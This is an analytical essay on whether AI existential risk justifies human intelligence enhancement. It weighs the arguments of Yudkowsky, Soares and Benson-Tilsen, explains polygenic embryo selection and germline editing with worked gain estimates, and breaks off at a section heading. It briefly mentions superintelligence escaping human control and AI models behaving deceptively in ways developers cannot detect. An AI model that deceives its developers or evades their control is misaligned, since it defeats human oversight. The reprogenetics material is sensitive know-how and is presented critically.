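# Whether existential risk from AI justifies pursuing human intelligence enhancement

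## The argument and the terms it uses

Human intelligence enhancement is any biological method of making living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. A small group of people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) promote it as a safety measure. They expect AI to far surpass people, fear that it could wipe out humanity, and doubt that anyone alive today can make it safe. They therefore want to raise people who could. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, described their hope to the Wall Street Journal: "the smarter humans are the ones that make AI safe" (Elinson, *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos*).

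Enhancement has many critics, most of whom object for reasons unrelated to AI. The emergency argument is the claim that the danger from AI is grave enough to outweigh their objections. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who worked there for seven years. According to Mother Jones (2026), Benson-Tilsen concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos.

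### Terms from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and a superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It arises because developers train modern systems, adjusting billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, instead of writing in its goals directly. Good behaviour during training does not prove that the system will pursue the intended goal in a new situation. Developers can notice and correct a failure in a weak system, but those who fear superintelligence think that its first serious failure could leave no chance for correction.

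### Intelligence and IQ

An IQ test is a set of mental tasks, such as completing patterns, defining words and holding numbers in memory. Test makers give the tasks to a large sample of people and convert the raw results to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, about 2% above 130, and about 1 in 740 above 145. An IQ is a position relative to other people, so a person with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

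In *HIA and X-risk part 2* ("HIA" is short for human intelligence amplification, the advocates' term), Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence more broadly, as roughly the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking rather than by money or physical strength. He includes judgement, creativity and philosophical ability, but not kindness or determination. In practice he uses IQ, because it is fairly easy to measure and a trait that is hard to measure is hard to raise. By "strong" enhancement he means a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. A 30-point gain would move someone from the middle of the population to about the top 2 percent.

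### Embryos and genes

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, collect the eggs, fertilize them in a laboratory, and let the embryos grow for a few days before transferring one to the womb. When a cycle yields several embryos, parents can test them and choose which to implant, which is called embryo selection. According to Mother Jones, patients in 44 percent of IVF cycles already screen for extra chromosomes and for disorders caused by a single gene, such as Tay-Sachs disease.

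Intelligence has no such single gene, so companies that offer to rank embryos by expected IQ use a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers first compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how much each variant goes with a higher or lower result. The score of an embryo is then

score = (b₁ × x₁) + (b₂ × x₂) + … + (bₙ × xₙ),

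where x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is that variant's estimated effect. If one variant went with a gain of 0.02 IQ points per copy, an embryo with two copies would get 0.04 points for it, and the laboratory would repeat the sum over thousands of variants. The result is a forecast with a wide margin of error. Parents can also choose only among their own embryos, which differ from one another less than strangers do. For a batch of five, estimates of the average gain run from 2.5 IQ points in a 2019 study to about 5 in the claims of one company, Nucleus Genomics, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

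Germline editing, unlike embryo selection, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the person who develops from it passes the change on to any children. The gene therapy that doctors already give to patients is not inherited. In 2025, for example, doctors in Philadelphia corrected a fault in the liver cells of an infant, KJ Muldoon, who will not pass on the correction. Mother Jones reported that Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States prohibit germline editing for reproduction. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and he went to prison for the editing.

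Advocates of strong enhancement generally hope to go beyond choosing among a handful of embryos by combining repeated selection or editing with in vitro gametogenesis. In vitro gametogenesis means making eggs or sperm from other cells, which nobody has yet achieved for human reproduction. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "reprogenetics" for all technologies that let parents influence a future child's genes.

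### The five premises

The emergency argument has five steps. Each could fail by itself.

1. *AI may well cause an existential catastrophe.* This is false if AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity will not arrive, or if aligning them turns out to be ordinary engineering.
2. *People as they are probably cannot prevent it.* This is false if today's researchers, perhaps with the help of AI, can solve alignment, or if governments can keep dangerous AI from being built for as long as necessary.
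3. *Markedly more intelligent people could prevent it.* This is false if the obstacle is something other than a shortage of intelligence, or if more intelligent people would speed up dangerous research as much as they speed up the remedy.
4. *Such people can be produced in time.* This is false if AGI arrives before they grow up, or if the available techniques yield gains too small to matter.
5. *The stakes outweigh the ordinary objections.* This is false if some objection holds however much is at stake, if enhancement is too unlikely to help, or if a less objectionable measure would do as well.

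Advocates differ over how likely the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares write as though it were close to certain unless the AI companies stop. Benson-Tilsen told Mother Jones that he put the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 percent. The argument can still hold at the lower figure, since few people would accept a one-in-five chance of extinction, but the lower the figure, the more the argument depends on its other premises.

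In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for human inadequacy by analogy with alchemy. They say alchemists regularly believed they were close to making gold because people are poor at telling real understanding from a pleasing theory. Science usually survives such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a superintelligence that escaped control would leave nobody to learn from the experiment. They also argue that handing the work to AI does not help, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best researchers would itself be dangerous, and researchers would have no way to check its answer.

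Yudkowsky and Soares also say that governments must first shut down frontier AI development, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades. This is in tension with the second premise, since it requires that people of ordinary ability can halt AI for a generation but not permanently. Benson-Tilsen answers that inspectors can find the data centres needed for large training runs, but theoretical work towards AGI needs only ordinary computers and conversation, so he expects it to be much harder to police. Some of that work would continue despite a halt, and humanity would eventually need another way out. His answer is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how far theoretical work can go without large machines.

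The least obvious step in the argument is the claim that smarter people would reduce the danger, and Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025), he starts with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for exposing status quo bias. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it probably helps. He adds that good outcomes are narrower targets than bad ones. For example, running a reactor takes more knowledge than melting one down. He also argues that foresight matters more than trial and error for problems that allow only one attempt.

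He gives more reasons for the opposite conclusion. Clever people are drawn to technical puzzles and high pay, and AI companies offer both. Research that makes AI more capable gives quick feedback and divides easily among many teams, while alignment research does neither, so extra intelligence may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and good judgement, which IQ tests capture poorly. And society's ways of restraining reckless people have adapted to people as they are now, so the present level of intelligence may be safer than a suddenly higher one.

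A commenter on the same essay pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. This is weak evidence about how people more intelligent than anyone yet seen would behave, but it does suggest that intelligence alone does not direct people to the right problem. Benson-Tilsen's usual reply is that the failure to direct talent well is itself a hard problem, and that solving it would take more brainpower. This shows that more intelligence might help, but not that the help would outweigh the harm, which is one of the questions he is still thinking through.

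The demands for large gains and for speed also conflict. Embryo selection is on sale now but yields only a few IQ points. The methods that might yield 30 or more do not yet work in humans, and a child born through any of them would take about 15 to 25 years to become a researcher.

Even so, an advocate can accept a small chance of success and still reach the conclusion, because the stakes are so large. In *New cause area* (2026), a post on a forum for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, Benson-Tilsen guesses that having strong enhancement ready ten years sooner would lower existential risk by about one percentage point, though he calls some of the assumptions behind the guess questionable. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million lives. This kind of multiplication gives the last premise its force, but it also makes critics uneasy, because a large enough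 number of lives would seem to outweigh any objection.

### The ordinary objections

Five objections apply to enhancement whatever its purpose.

*Safety of the child.* The child bears the consequences of a mistake. With selection, the main dangers are a misleading score and the chance that variants linked to high IQ also have unwanted effects. Benson-Tilsen puts the correlation between IQ and autism at about 0.2, which is slight, and says that higher IQ tends to go with lower rates of other psychiatric conditions. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body of US fertility doctors, concluded in 2025 that current evidence does not support the "predictive accuracy, safety, or clinical value" of polygenic screening, even for disease. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) also places the selection of traits such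 as intelligence outside reproductive medicine. Editing carries a more serious risk, because an error would pass to later generations. Selection also raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the parents had chosen another embryo, a different child would exist, so it is hard to say that the choice harmed the child they have.

One objection is that an embryo cannot consent. Parents make many decisions that their children never agreed to, including whom to have them with, so the objection needs a reason why a genetic choice is worse. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argued that people who could once blame only chance for their traits would now have someone to blame, even for a decision to leave their genes alone. The commenter preferred methods that adults could choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen agrees that these would be better but considers them speculative and hard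 to speed up.

*Treating a child as a means.* The bioethicist J. Benjamin Hurlbut told Axios (2025) that screening turns what should begin as love and anticipation into evaluation. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), writing from the political right in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, also warned that screening erodes unconditional love. This instrumentalization objection applies more strongly to the emergency argument. A parent who picks the embryo with the highest score may simply want the child to have a good life, whereas a plan to produce alignment researchers gives children a task before they are born.

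*Inequality.* Parents in Silicon Valley pay up to $50,000 for the new genetic tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Critics predict a hereditary upper class. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, Madsen Pirie replies that medical luxuries become cheap and that a national ban would limit the technology to people who can travel.

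Eugenics refers to programmes and movements that tried to improve a population's heredity by influencing who reproduces. It led to forced sterilization in the United States and murder in Nazi Germany. Defenders of enhancement answer that states ordered those crimes, while parents now choose freely. A critic on the forum told Benson-Tilsen that inventors' good intentions do little to settle the question, because inventors do not decide how governments use their technology.

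### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI risk justifies enhancement may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one may not affect another.

The *supplementary claim* is that enhancement is permissible anyway, and AI adds a reason to pursue it. Pirie makes the case without relying on AI, arguing that healthier and cleverer people invent more, cure more and live longer. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly assert that modest enhancement is "a net-positive technology on its own terms". This claim requires the five objections to fail, or to weigh less than the benefits, even when extinction risk is left out. A reader could therefore accept the conclusion while doubting everything said about AI, but should reject it if any one objection seems decisive. A post on the website of Howard Gardner, the psychologist known for his theory of multiple intelligences, suggests that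 parents who want high-scoring babies may cite the danger from AI to justify a choice they would make regardless.

The *tie-breaking claim* is that the ordinary reasons for and against enhancement are closely balanced, and AI risk tips the balance in its favor. Someone might think the health benefits of embryo selection roughly match the worries about accuracy and unequal access. Even a small chance of averting a catastrophe would then be enough to justify it. The assumed balance is the weak point, because anyone who relies on this claim has to show that the objections can be weighed against the benefits and that the two are nearly equal for the technique in question. That may be true of choosing among existing embryos but not of gene editing.

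The *overriding claim* is that the risk from AI outweighs objections that would otherwise be decisive. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, founders of the now defunct company Bootstrap Bio, came close to making it when they wrote in a 2023 essay that "the lives of literally everyone" depended on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the ethical issues "have to be weighed against the cost of letting superintelligence kill us all", provided that no other solution seems similarly promising. This claim needs all five premises. It is also the only one of the three that would permit an act its defenders admit is wrong in normal times, so past emergencies are most relevant to it.

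Benson-Tilsen does not rest his case for reprogenetics on the danger from AI, although that danger brought him to the field. He wants a "motivational firewall" between his fear of AI and the programme he proposes, so that nobody can use a benefit to humanity to pressure people into reproductive choices. He tries to show that reprogenetics is good even for those who do not believe in the danger. His stated position is therefore the supplementary claim.

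## The proposal to halt AI and raise smarter people

The advocates agree that people today cannot make advanced AI safe, but they disagree about whom to enhance, how to do it, and what the enhanced people should do afterwards. The differences matter because an objection that defeats one plan may not defeat another.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: stop AI first

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment looks solvable in principle. They hope that enhancement would cure the kind of self-deception that misled the alchemists. As an example of better judgement, they cite Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, decades before satellite clocks matched its predictions. They suggest that people a step or two above Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalizing and might eventually be right whenever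 they expected an idea to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares want AI halted first because their plan needs many enhanced researchers and a long time. These researchers would not win a six-year race against the AI companies, and the plan would not protect against an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to work for a halt with people who reject enhancement, and to argue later about whether governments should ban or subsidize it. They call enhancement the most promising of several routes that avoid AI, but admit it may well fail.

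This order of events limits how far the danger from AI can justify enhancement. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, enhancement cannot help while the companies are racing. Once a halt holds, the danger is no longer immediate, and governments would have time to fund safety studies and hear objections at the usual pace. The emergency argument is therefore strongest when governments have stopped AI but nobody expects the halt to last.

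Yudkowsky and Soares also say that "modest" enhancement is not a drastic measure. A person slightly cleverer than von Neumann is modest compared with a superintelligence, but extraordinary compared with the general population, and far beyond what a gain of a few IQ points from embryo selection could produce. Such small gains look harmless, but they would not yield the researchers the plan calls for, so their mildness does not justify the much larger enhancement it needs.

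### Denecke and Korpan: edit living adults

In their 2023 essay, *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan proposed editing the brain cells of living people. Recent progress in AI had persuaded them that embryo selection might come too late, since the children would first have to grow up. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind had described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Denecke and Korpan's alternative was to make alignment researchers smarter and then "kindly ask" them to solve alignment.

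They estimated that between 10,000 and 24,000 genetic variants influence intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points, and that the effects mostly add up. Editing would change unfavourable variants into favourable ones. An adult would gain much less than an embryo from the same list of edits, for five reasons. About half the edits would succeed in a typical brain cell. Each would have about half its usual effect, because some of the genes do their work while the brain is developing. The tools could reach about 90% of the variants, about 98% of the variants lie in stretches of DNA that seemed safe to edit, and editing errors would cost about 5% of the benefit. Multiplied together,

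0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21,

so an adult would get about a fifth of the gain that perfect edits would give an embryo.

A larger obstacle was knowing which variants to change. The best predictors of intelligence at the time were based on data from about 135,000 people. Denecke and Korpan calculated that with data from three million people, 2,500 edits might raise an adult's IQ by more than 100 points. That figure deserves little weight because the same additive model implies that a genome with an IQ of about 900 is possible, a result they compared to reaching the moon by climbing a very tall ladder.

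The editing tools also have to get into the brain. Denecke and Korpan proposed packing them in tiny bubbles of fat, like those in the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, and injecting them into the bloodstream. The bubbles would have to escape the liver, which traps most of them, and then cross the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. A commenter on *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence with Gene Editing* who manages a laboratory that re-engineers immune cells to attack cancer wrote that choosing and making edits was relatively easy, but delivering them inside a living body on any scale was hard.

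Enhancing adult researchers is ethically the most attractive of the plans, because they can consent, understand the purpose, and start work without a twenty-year wait. It is also the plan least supported by data. Benson-Tilsen points out that researchers can study how genes affect intelligence by comparing people born with different genes. But those people carried their variants from conception, so the comparison gives little evidence about what happens when a doctor changes the variants in an adult brain.

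Their company, Bootstrap Bio, openly aimed to raise human intelligence. Its early investors included Malcolm and Simone Collins, prominent campaigners for higher birth rates. Denecke told Mother Jones that the company had closed for lack of funding. We can infer little about the biology from the closure, but investors did fund a related company, Preventive, which started in 2025 with $30 million. Preventive also wants to edit embryos, but says it aims only to prevent disease.

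### Benson-Tilsen: let parents choose

After about a decade of work on alignment, Benson-Tilsen concluded that giving the field more money currently achieves almost nothing. In the discussion under *New cause area*, he said the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a campaign for a worldwide ban on AGI research or on human intelligence enhancement. He called this a controversial opinion.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of enhanced researchers inside a carefully designed institution. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that any parents who want the technology can have it. He thinks giving it only to morally good people would be unworkable and wrong. The children could do whatever they liked with their abilities, including building AI. He is unsure whether they would help by solving alignment or by finding another way to make the world safe, and he has become pessimistic about alignment.

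His plan treats the children better than a plan that assigns them a job, but it gives up control over whether they help. It reduces the danger only if a more intelligent population, left to itself, handles AI better than the present one. Benson-Tilsen examined whether it would in two essays, one on the benefits and one on the harms. Both assume that AGI will kill everyone if anyone builds it before solving alignment.

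### Reasons to expect a benefit

Benson-Tilsen's first argument in his essay on the benefits, published in November 2025 under the name tsvibt, is that Yudkowsky and most of the other people whose judgement on existential risk he trusts recommend enhancement. Their agreement adds little support, because they share many premises and probably learned some of them from one another.

He then applies the reversal test, relying on the claim that a less intelligent humanity would face no less danger from AI. He gives no argument for this claim, and his other assumptions count against it. If AGI is deadly and only clever people can build it, a species not intelligent enough to invent the transistor would be safe from it. That species would also be poorer, sicker and less able to cope with other disasters, but his question is about AGI. Bostrom and Ord designed the test to make people who oppose a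 change in either direction explain why, which opponents can do in this case.

Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones, especially when only one attempt is possible. He adds that people who only want a large effect get many attempts, because a failed attempt at AGI does no harm and teaches them something. He infers that extra brainpower helps careful people more than reckless ones.

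If AGI takes fewer ideas to build than to make safe, smarter researchers working on both problems will build it before they can make it safe. Adding smarter researchers clearly helps only if ordinary researchers are already close to AGI, because the newcomers would then speed up safety work much more than they speed up AGI. But in that case, AGI will probably arrive before the enhanced children grow up. If AGI is distant because it requires deep new ideas, the children will grow up in time but may supply those ideas. An enforced halt would avoid this dilemma by keeping AGI from being built even when it is within reach. Benson-Tilsen argues that faster progress on enhancement would be worthwhile even if AGI is expected fairly soon, but his case seems to need a halt almost as much as Yudkowsky and Soares's does.

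He also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. Its promoters promise cures, longer lives and cheap goods, and millions of exceptionally able people might provide the same things without the risk. A commenter on the 2026 post replied that companies pursue AGI because they think they can build it and expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner than any genius. When another commenter doubted that society would give up AGI, Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain too. The argument may work better on governments, since a minister proposing a ban could tell voters that the cures would come another way, though voters would have no evidence for that promise until the first enhanced people had worked for some years.

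Finally, Benson-Tilsen expects smarter people to see the danger. He compares them to someone who understands exponential growth and is alarmed by the first thousand cases of an epidemic. He adds that AI researchers can easily dismiss warnings from people who know less than they do, but would find it harder to dismiss a large number of obviously smarter people who agreed that AGI must not be built. He admits that very smart people can still talk themselves into convenient beliefs.

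The heads of the AI companies are a discouraging example, because they noticed the danger and their companies have still continued to build more powerful systems. Mother Jones quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that researchers cannot reliably predict or rule out deceptive behaviour in their models because they do not understand how the models work inside. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that humans might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Greater insight does not remove a company's reason to continue when it expects its rivals to continue.

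The commenter who observed that few very intelligent people work on AI risk offered a broader version of this evidence. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he estimated that 11 million people, or 1 in 740 worldwide, have IQs above 145. He concluded that strategic competence, meaning the ability to recognize the most important problem and act on it, hardly grows with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen objected to the number because test makers set the average of 100 in rich and healthy countries. The commenter recalculated with different assumptions and got figures from 1 million to 7.5 million. The correction does not refute his point, since even a million people is a large number to have produced so few who work on AI risk.

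Benson-Tilsen tentatively answers that strategic competence requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More IQ helps people who have these other traits and partly makes up for their absence in people who don't. If, for illustration, one highly intelligent person in 10,000 has them, the 7.5 million people would include 750 strategists, and 10,000 enhanced children would add one more. The plan would be worthwhile only if the new strategist could do what the existing 750 cannot.

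A commenter on the 2026 post told Benson-Tilsen that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise children's IQ for less than a dollar per point by reducing their contact with lead. Benson-Tilsen called it a fantastic intervention if the figure was right, but said that he mainly wanted more "very very smart people", and that lead can only be removed once. His argument depends on people at the extreme top of the intelligence range, and there is the least evidence about how they would behave.

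### Reasons to expect harm

Benson-Tilsen wrote the essay on the harms to see whether he could talk himself out of the project. He thinks some of its reasons are wrong or overstated, but says others "give me some real pause".

He first considers how enhancement would affect the speed of AI research. Theoretical work would gain most directly, because it lacks ideas that are hard to come up with. Large training runs would gain indirectly, because their backers have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. Today's young researchers choose AI research even though warnings about AI are easy to find, so enhanced children might well do the same.

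An enhancement programme could do harm by speeding up AI development within months of its announcement, while its benefits would not arrive until the enhanced children grew up, about twenty years later. AI companies might hurry because they feared that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and a government might race towards AGI because a rival was enhancing its citizens.

To explain why alignment would gain less than AI capabilities, he compares it to an unsolved problem in computer science, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have shown that whole families of proof cannot settle it, and a newcomer who has not learned why will probably waste years on one of them. He argues that alignment research also advances by ruling things out one after another, so extra people often duplicate each other's work. It benefits mainly from a few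 extraordinary minds, whereas capabilities research also benefits from many fairly clever ones. If he is right, the weak enhancement already on sale is the worst kind for AI safety, because a few extra IQ points would add fairly clever people, who would help capabilities more than alignment.

Speeding up work on AGI and alignment equally would not be enough either. Suppose AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives after 15 years and the solution after 30. AGI still comes first, and governments have 15 fewer years to agree on a ban.

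That loss matters because greater intelligence would do little to speed up regulation. Campaigners have to explain the danger, officials need time to absorb it, and states have to negotiate. The people doing this work are already adults, and few of them would be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares the likely result to tax evasion and film piracy, where enforcers struggle to keep up with new ways of breaking the law. A bitter dispute over enhancement could also draw political attention away from AI. Benson-Tilsen argues elsewhere that widely available enhancement would strengthen the law-abiding majority against the reckless few. That might be true after several generations, but the first enhanced adults would be a small minority among voters and officials.

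Enhancement might also raise ability without raising wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Since no test of wisdom is comparable to an IQ test, developers would probably raise IQ alone. One commenter on the 2026 post suggested offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement, such as greater empathy, but admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. Benson-Tilsen observes that personality is much harder to predict from genes, which suggests that nobody could supply the moral enhancement.

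The last group of harms concerns power. The first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes, and receive more trust than they deserved. Parents who adopt a controversial technology early may care less than others about social norms and raise their children to serve the parents' causes. Parents who conceive a child to save the world from AI would be a clear example. When Mother Jones asked what would stop billionaire investors from taking control of the technology, Benson-Tilsen conceded that he did not have a great answer.

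A halt on AI would remove much of the harm from faster AI research, because companies could no longer turn new ideas into large systems. But the halt would itself have to withstand the pressure on regulation, and it would not address the imbalance between ability and wisdom or the concentration of power.

Benson-Tilsen also doubts the sincerity of people who say that enhancement would raise the risk. He argues that if they believed society uses intelligence for bad ends, they would work on repairing society. Even if every critic were insincere, the harms they warn of would be no less likely.

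### Whether enhanced people would share human aims

Even if enhancement produced the researchers in time, others would have to trust them with the most powerful technology ever built. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as other people, and the smartest people today have the same basic social motives as everyone else. An AI trained to sound friendly might have entirely different motives.

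Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim on the condition that the people are visibly altruistic at the start, become smarter slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. They call it reasonable to fear that these people might seize power, but consider that problem much more tractable than controlling a superintelligence.

Their conditions fit adults better than embryos. An institution can choose kind adults and enhance them in stages, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will be kind. An institution that enhanced embryos would have to wait until the children grew up and then recruit the trustworthy ones. The others would be equally intelligent and free to work elsewhere, perhaps for an AI company.

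Some critics argue that strongly enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Developers can test an AI system in simulated situations, record its internal processing, restore it to an earlier state and retrain it, none of which they can do to a person. They can also copy a trustworthy system exactly, whereas every enhanced person would be different and each would have to be trustworthy. A geneticist who tried to select for good character would wait about twenty years for each result. If some of the enhanced adults proved dangerous, nobody could switch them off or retrain them without committing a grave wrong. These critics add that people learn their morals largely through culture and language, which AI systems also learn from, so being human is less of an advantage than it seems.

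These critics are right that humans already include selfish, deceptive and power-hungry people, some of them brilliant, so "pre-aligned" is an overstatement. Their comparison with AI is weaker. Inspecting a system is useful only to someone who can interpret the results, and Amodei's admission suggests that developers often cannot. A system can also learn an accurate description of human morality without caring about it. Societies, by contrast, have centuries of experience restraining ambitious people through courts, elections and divided authority, although those institutions depend on the people they restrain not being vastly cleverer than the people who run them.

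The critics are thinking of millions of people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, who would come to run science and the economy, while Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a limited group slightly more intelligent than the best scientists in history. Past experience is somewhat reassuring about the smaller group, since great scientists have varied in character about as much as other people do. But one ruthless member of a group entrusted with superintelligence could do enormous harm.

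A commenter on the forum post *Biological superintelligence, the holy grail of AI safety* doubted that human decency extends to weaker beings at all, citing factory farming as what people did with their intelligence once they had power over animals. The commenter wanted two steps in morality for every step in capability. The comparison with factory farming is imperfect, because enhanced people would grow up in ordinary families and belong to the same species as everyone else.

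Another commenter warned Benson-Tilsen in 2026 that people who believe themselves genetically superior have usually mistreated those they look down on. He replied that enhanced children would vary a great deal, so no clear line would separate them from other children, and that the technology should be cheap and should first appear in a liberal democracy. Whether a clear line appears depends on the size of the gain. If both groups had the usual spread of scores, their distributions would overlap by about 87% after a gain of 5 IQ points and by about 10% after a gain of 50. His point about variation therefore holds for gains too small to help with alignment, but not for the largest gains he hopes for.

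## What embryo screening and editing can do for intelligence

Embryo selection raises IQ by far less than the 30 to 50 points that the emergency argument requires, largely because a couple's embryos differ little and current polygenic scores predict IQ poorly.

### Choosing among one couple's embryos

In the autumn of 2025 Nucleus Genomics put up posters in the New York subway declaring "IQ is 50% genetic", as Freedom Bunker reported. The figure is an estimate of heritability, the share of the differences in IQ among people that is associated with differences in their genes. Parents who select an embryo get much less than the slogan suggests, partly because a polygenic score captures only some of the genetic influence. Their choice is also limited because every embryo inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, and siblings show only about half of the genetic variation in the population.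 The other half consists of differences between families, which a couple choosing among their own embryos cannot use.

The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is approximately

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2),

where n is the number of embryos and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. Dividing R² by 2 removes the differences between families. The square root converts a share of variation into a spread, and multiplying by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, expresses that spread in points. The remaining term, i(n), is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

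If a score predicts 10% of the variation (R² = 0.10), the square root of half that is about 0.224, and 15 times 0.224 is about 3.35 points. Multiplying by 1.16 gives a gain of 3.9 points with five embryos, and multiplying by 1.54 gives 5.2 points with ten. The table applies the formula to this score, a 2019 score that predicted 4.3%, and the 19% that Nucleus claimed in 2026.

| Embryos | Gain if the score predicts 4.3% | Gain if it predicts 10% | Gain if it predicts 19% |
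|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 15.0 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain in intelligence, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Using a genetic score that predicts four times as much of the variation in intelligence also doubles the gain.

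The 4.3% score comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paired the genomes of young Greek men at random, as if the men were couples, and simulated the children of 500 pairs. In the simulation, the top-scoring embryo was about 3 IQ points above the average with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle. The researchers predicted that a score four times as powerful would raise the gain with ten embryos to about 6 points, which is roughly what companies now claim.

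An average gain does not guarantee a gain for any particular child. In one of their examples, parents of average IQ choose among ten embryos with a score that predicts 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below 100. Karavani and colleagues also studied 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, although the score predicted about 24% of the variation in height, more than any company claims for intelligence.

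Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* lists further reasons to expect smaller gains in practice. Older women produce fewer usable embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Parents who select for several traits gain less on each. Selecting for IQ may also slightly raise the risk of anorexia and autism.

Screening out a disease can leave few embryos from which to select for intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a couple in which the husband carries a variant that causes a degenerative nerve disorder. Three cycles of IVF gave them eight embryos with normal chromosomes, and only three of those lacked the variant. If they had then chosen among the three by predicted IQ, they could have expected a gain of 2 to 4 points.

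### Siblings and people of other ancestries

R² in the formula has to reflect how well the score distinguishes siblings, but many published figures come from comparisons of strangers, who differ in upbringing as well as genes. Parents with more education pass on some of the variants associated with their success and also tend to provide a home that helps with tests, so a score trained on strangers credits the variants with both effects. Embryos of one couple would grow up in the same home, so the part of the prediction that reflects the home cannot help to choose between them.

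The best genetic score for years of education predicts about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, according to Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis's magazine. A drop that large would cut the gain from selecting embryos by about 40%. Genetic scores for intelligence seem to lose less of their predictive power among siblings.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, describes a large study in which genetic variants linked to higher test results when children carried them tended to be linked to lower results when only the parents did. The correlation between the two effects was about −0.59. The article suggests that this reflects an undetected flaw in the data rather than a real biological effect. Either way, a polygenic score trained on unrelated people mixes the two effects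 in unknown proportions.

Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the volunteers in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestors. Many of the variants in a score do not affect the brain themselves but are usually inherited together with a nearby variant that does. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so a marker that is informative in one may be useless in another. According to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic account of a score by the company Herasight, the score kept 64% of its strength among Black Americans. If "strength" means the correlation between the score and IQ, a gain of 5 points would shrink to about 3. Merchant says the education score predicts almost nothing among people of colour.

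### What the companies claim

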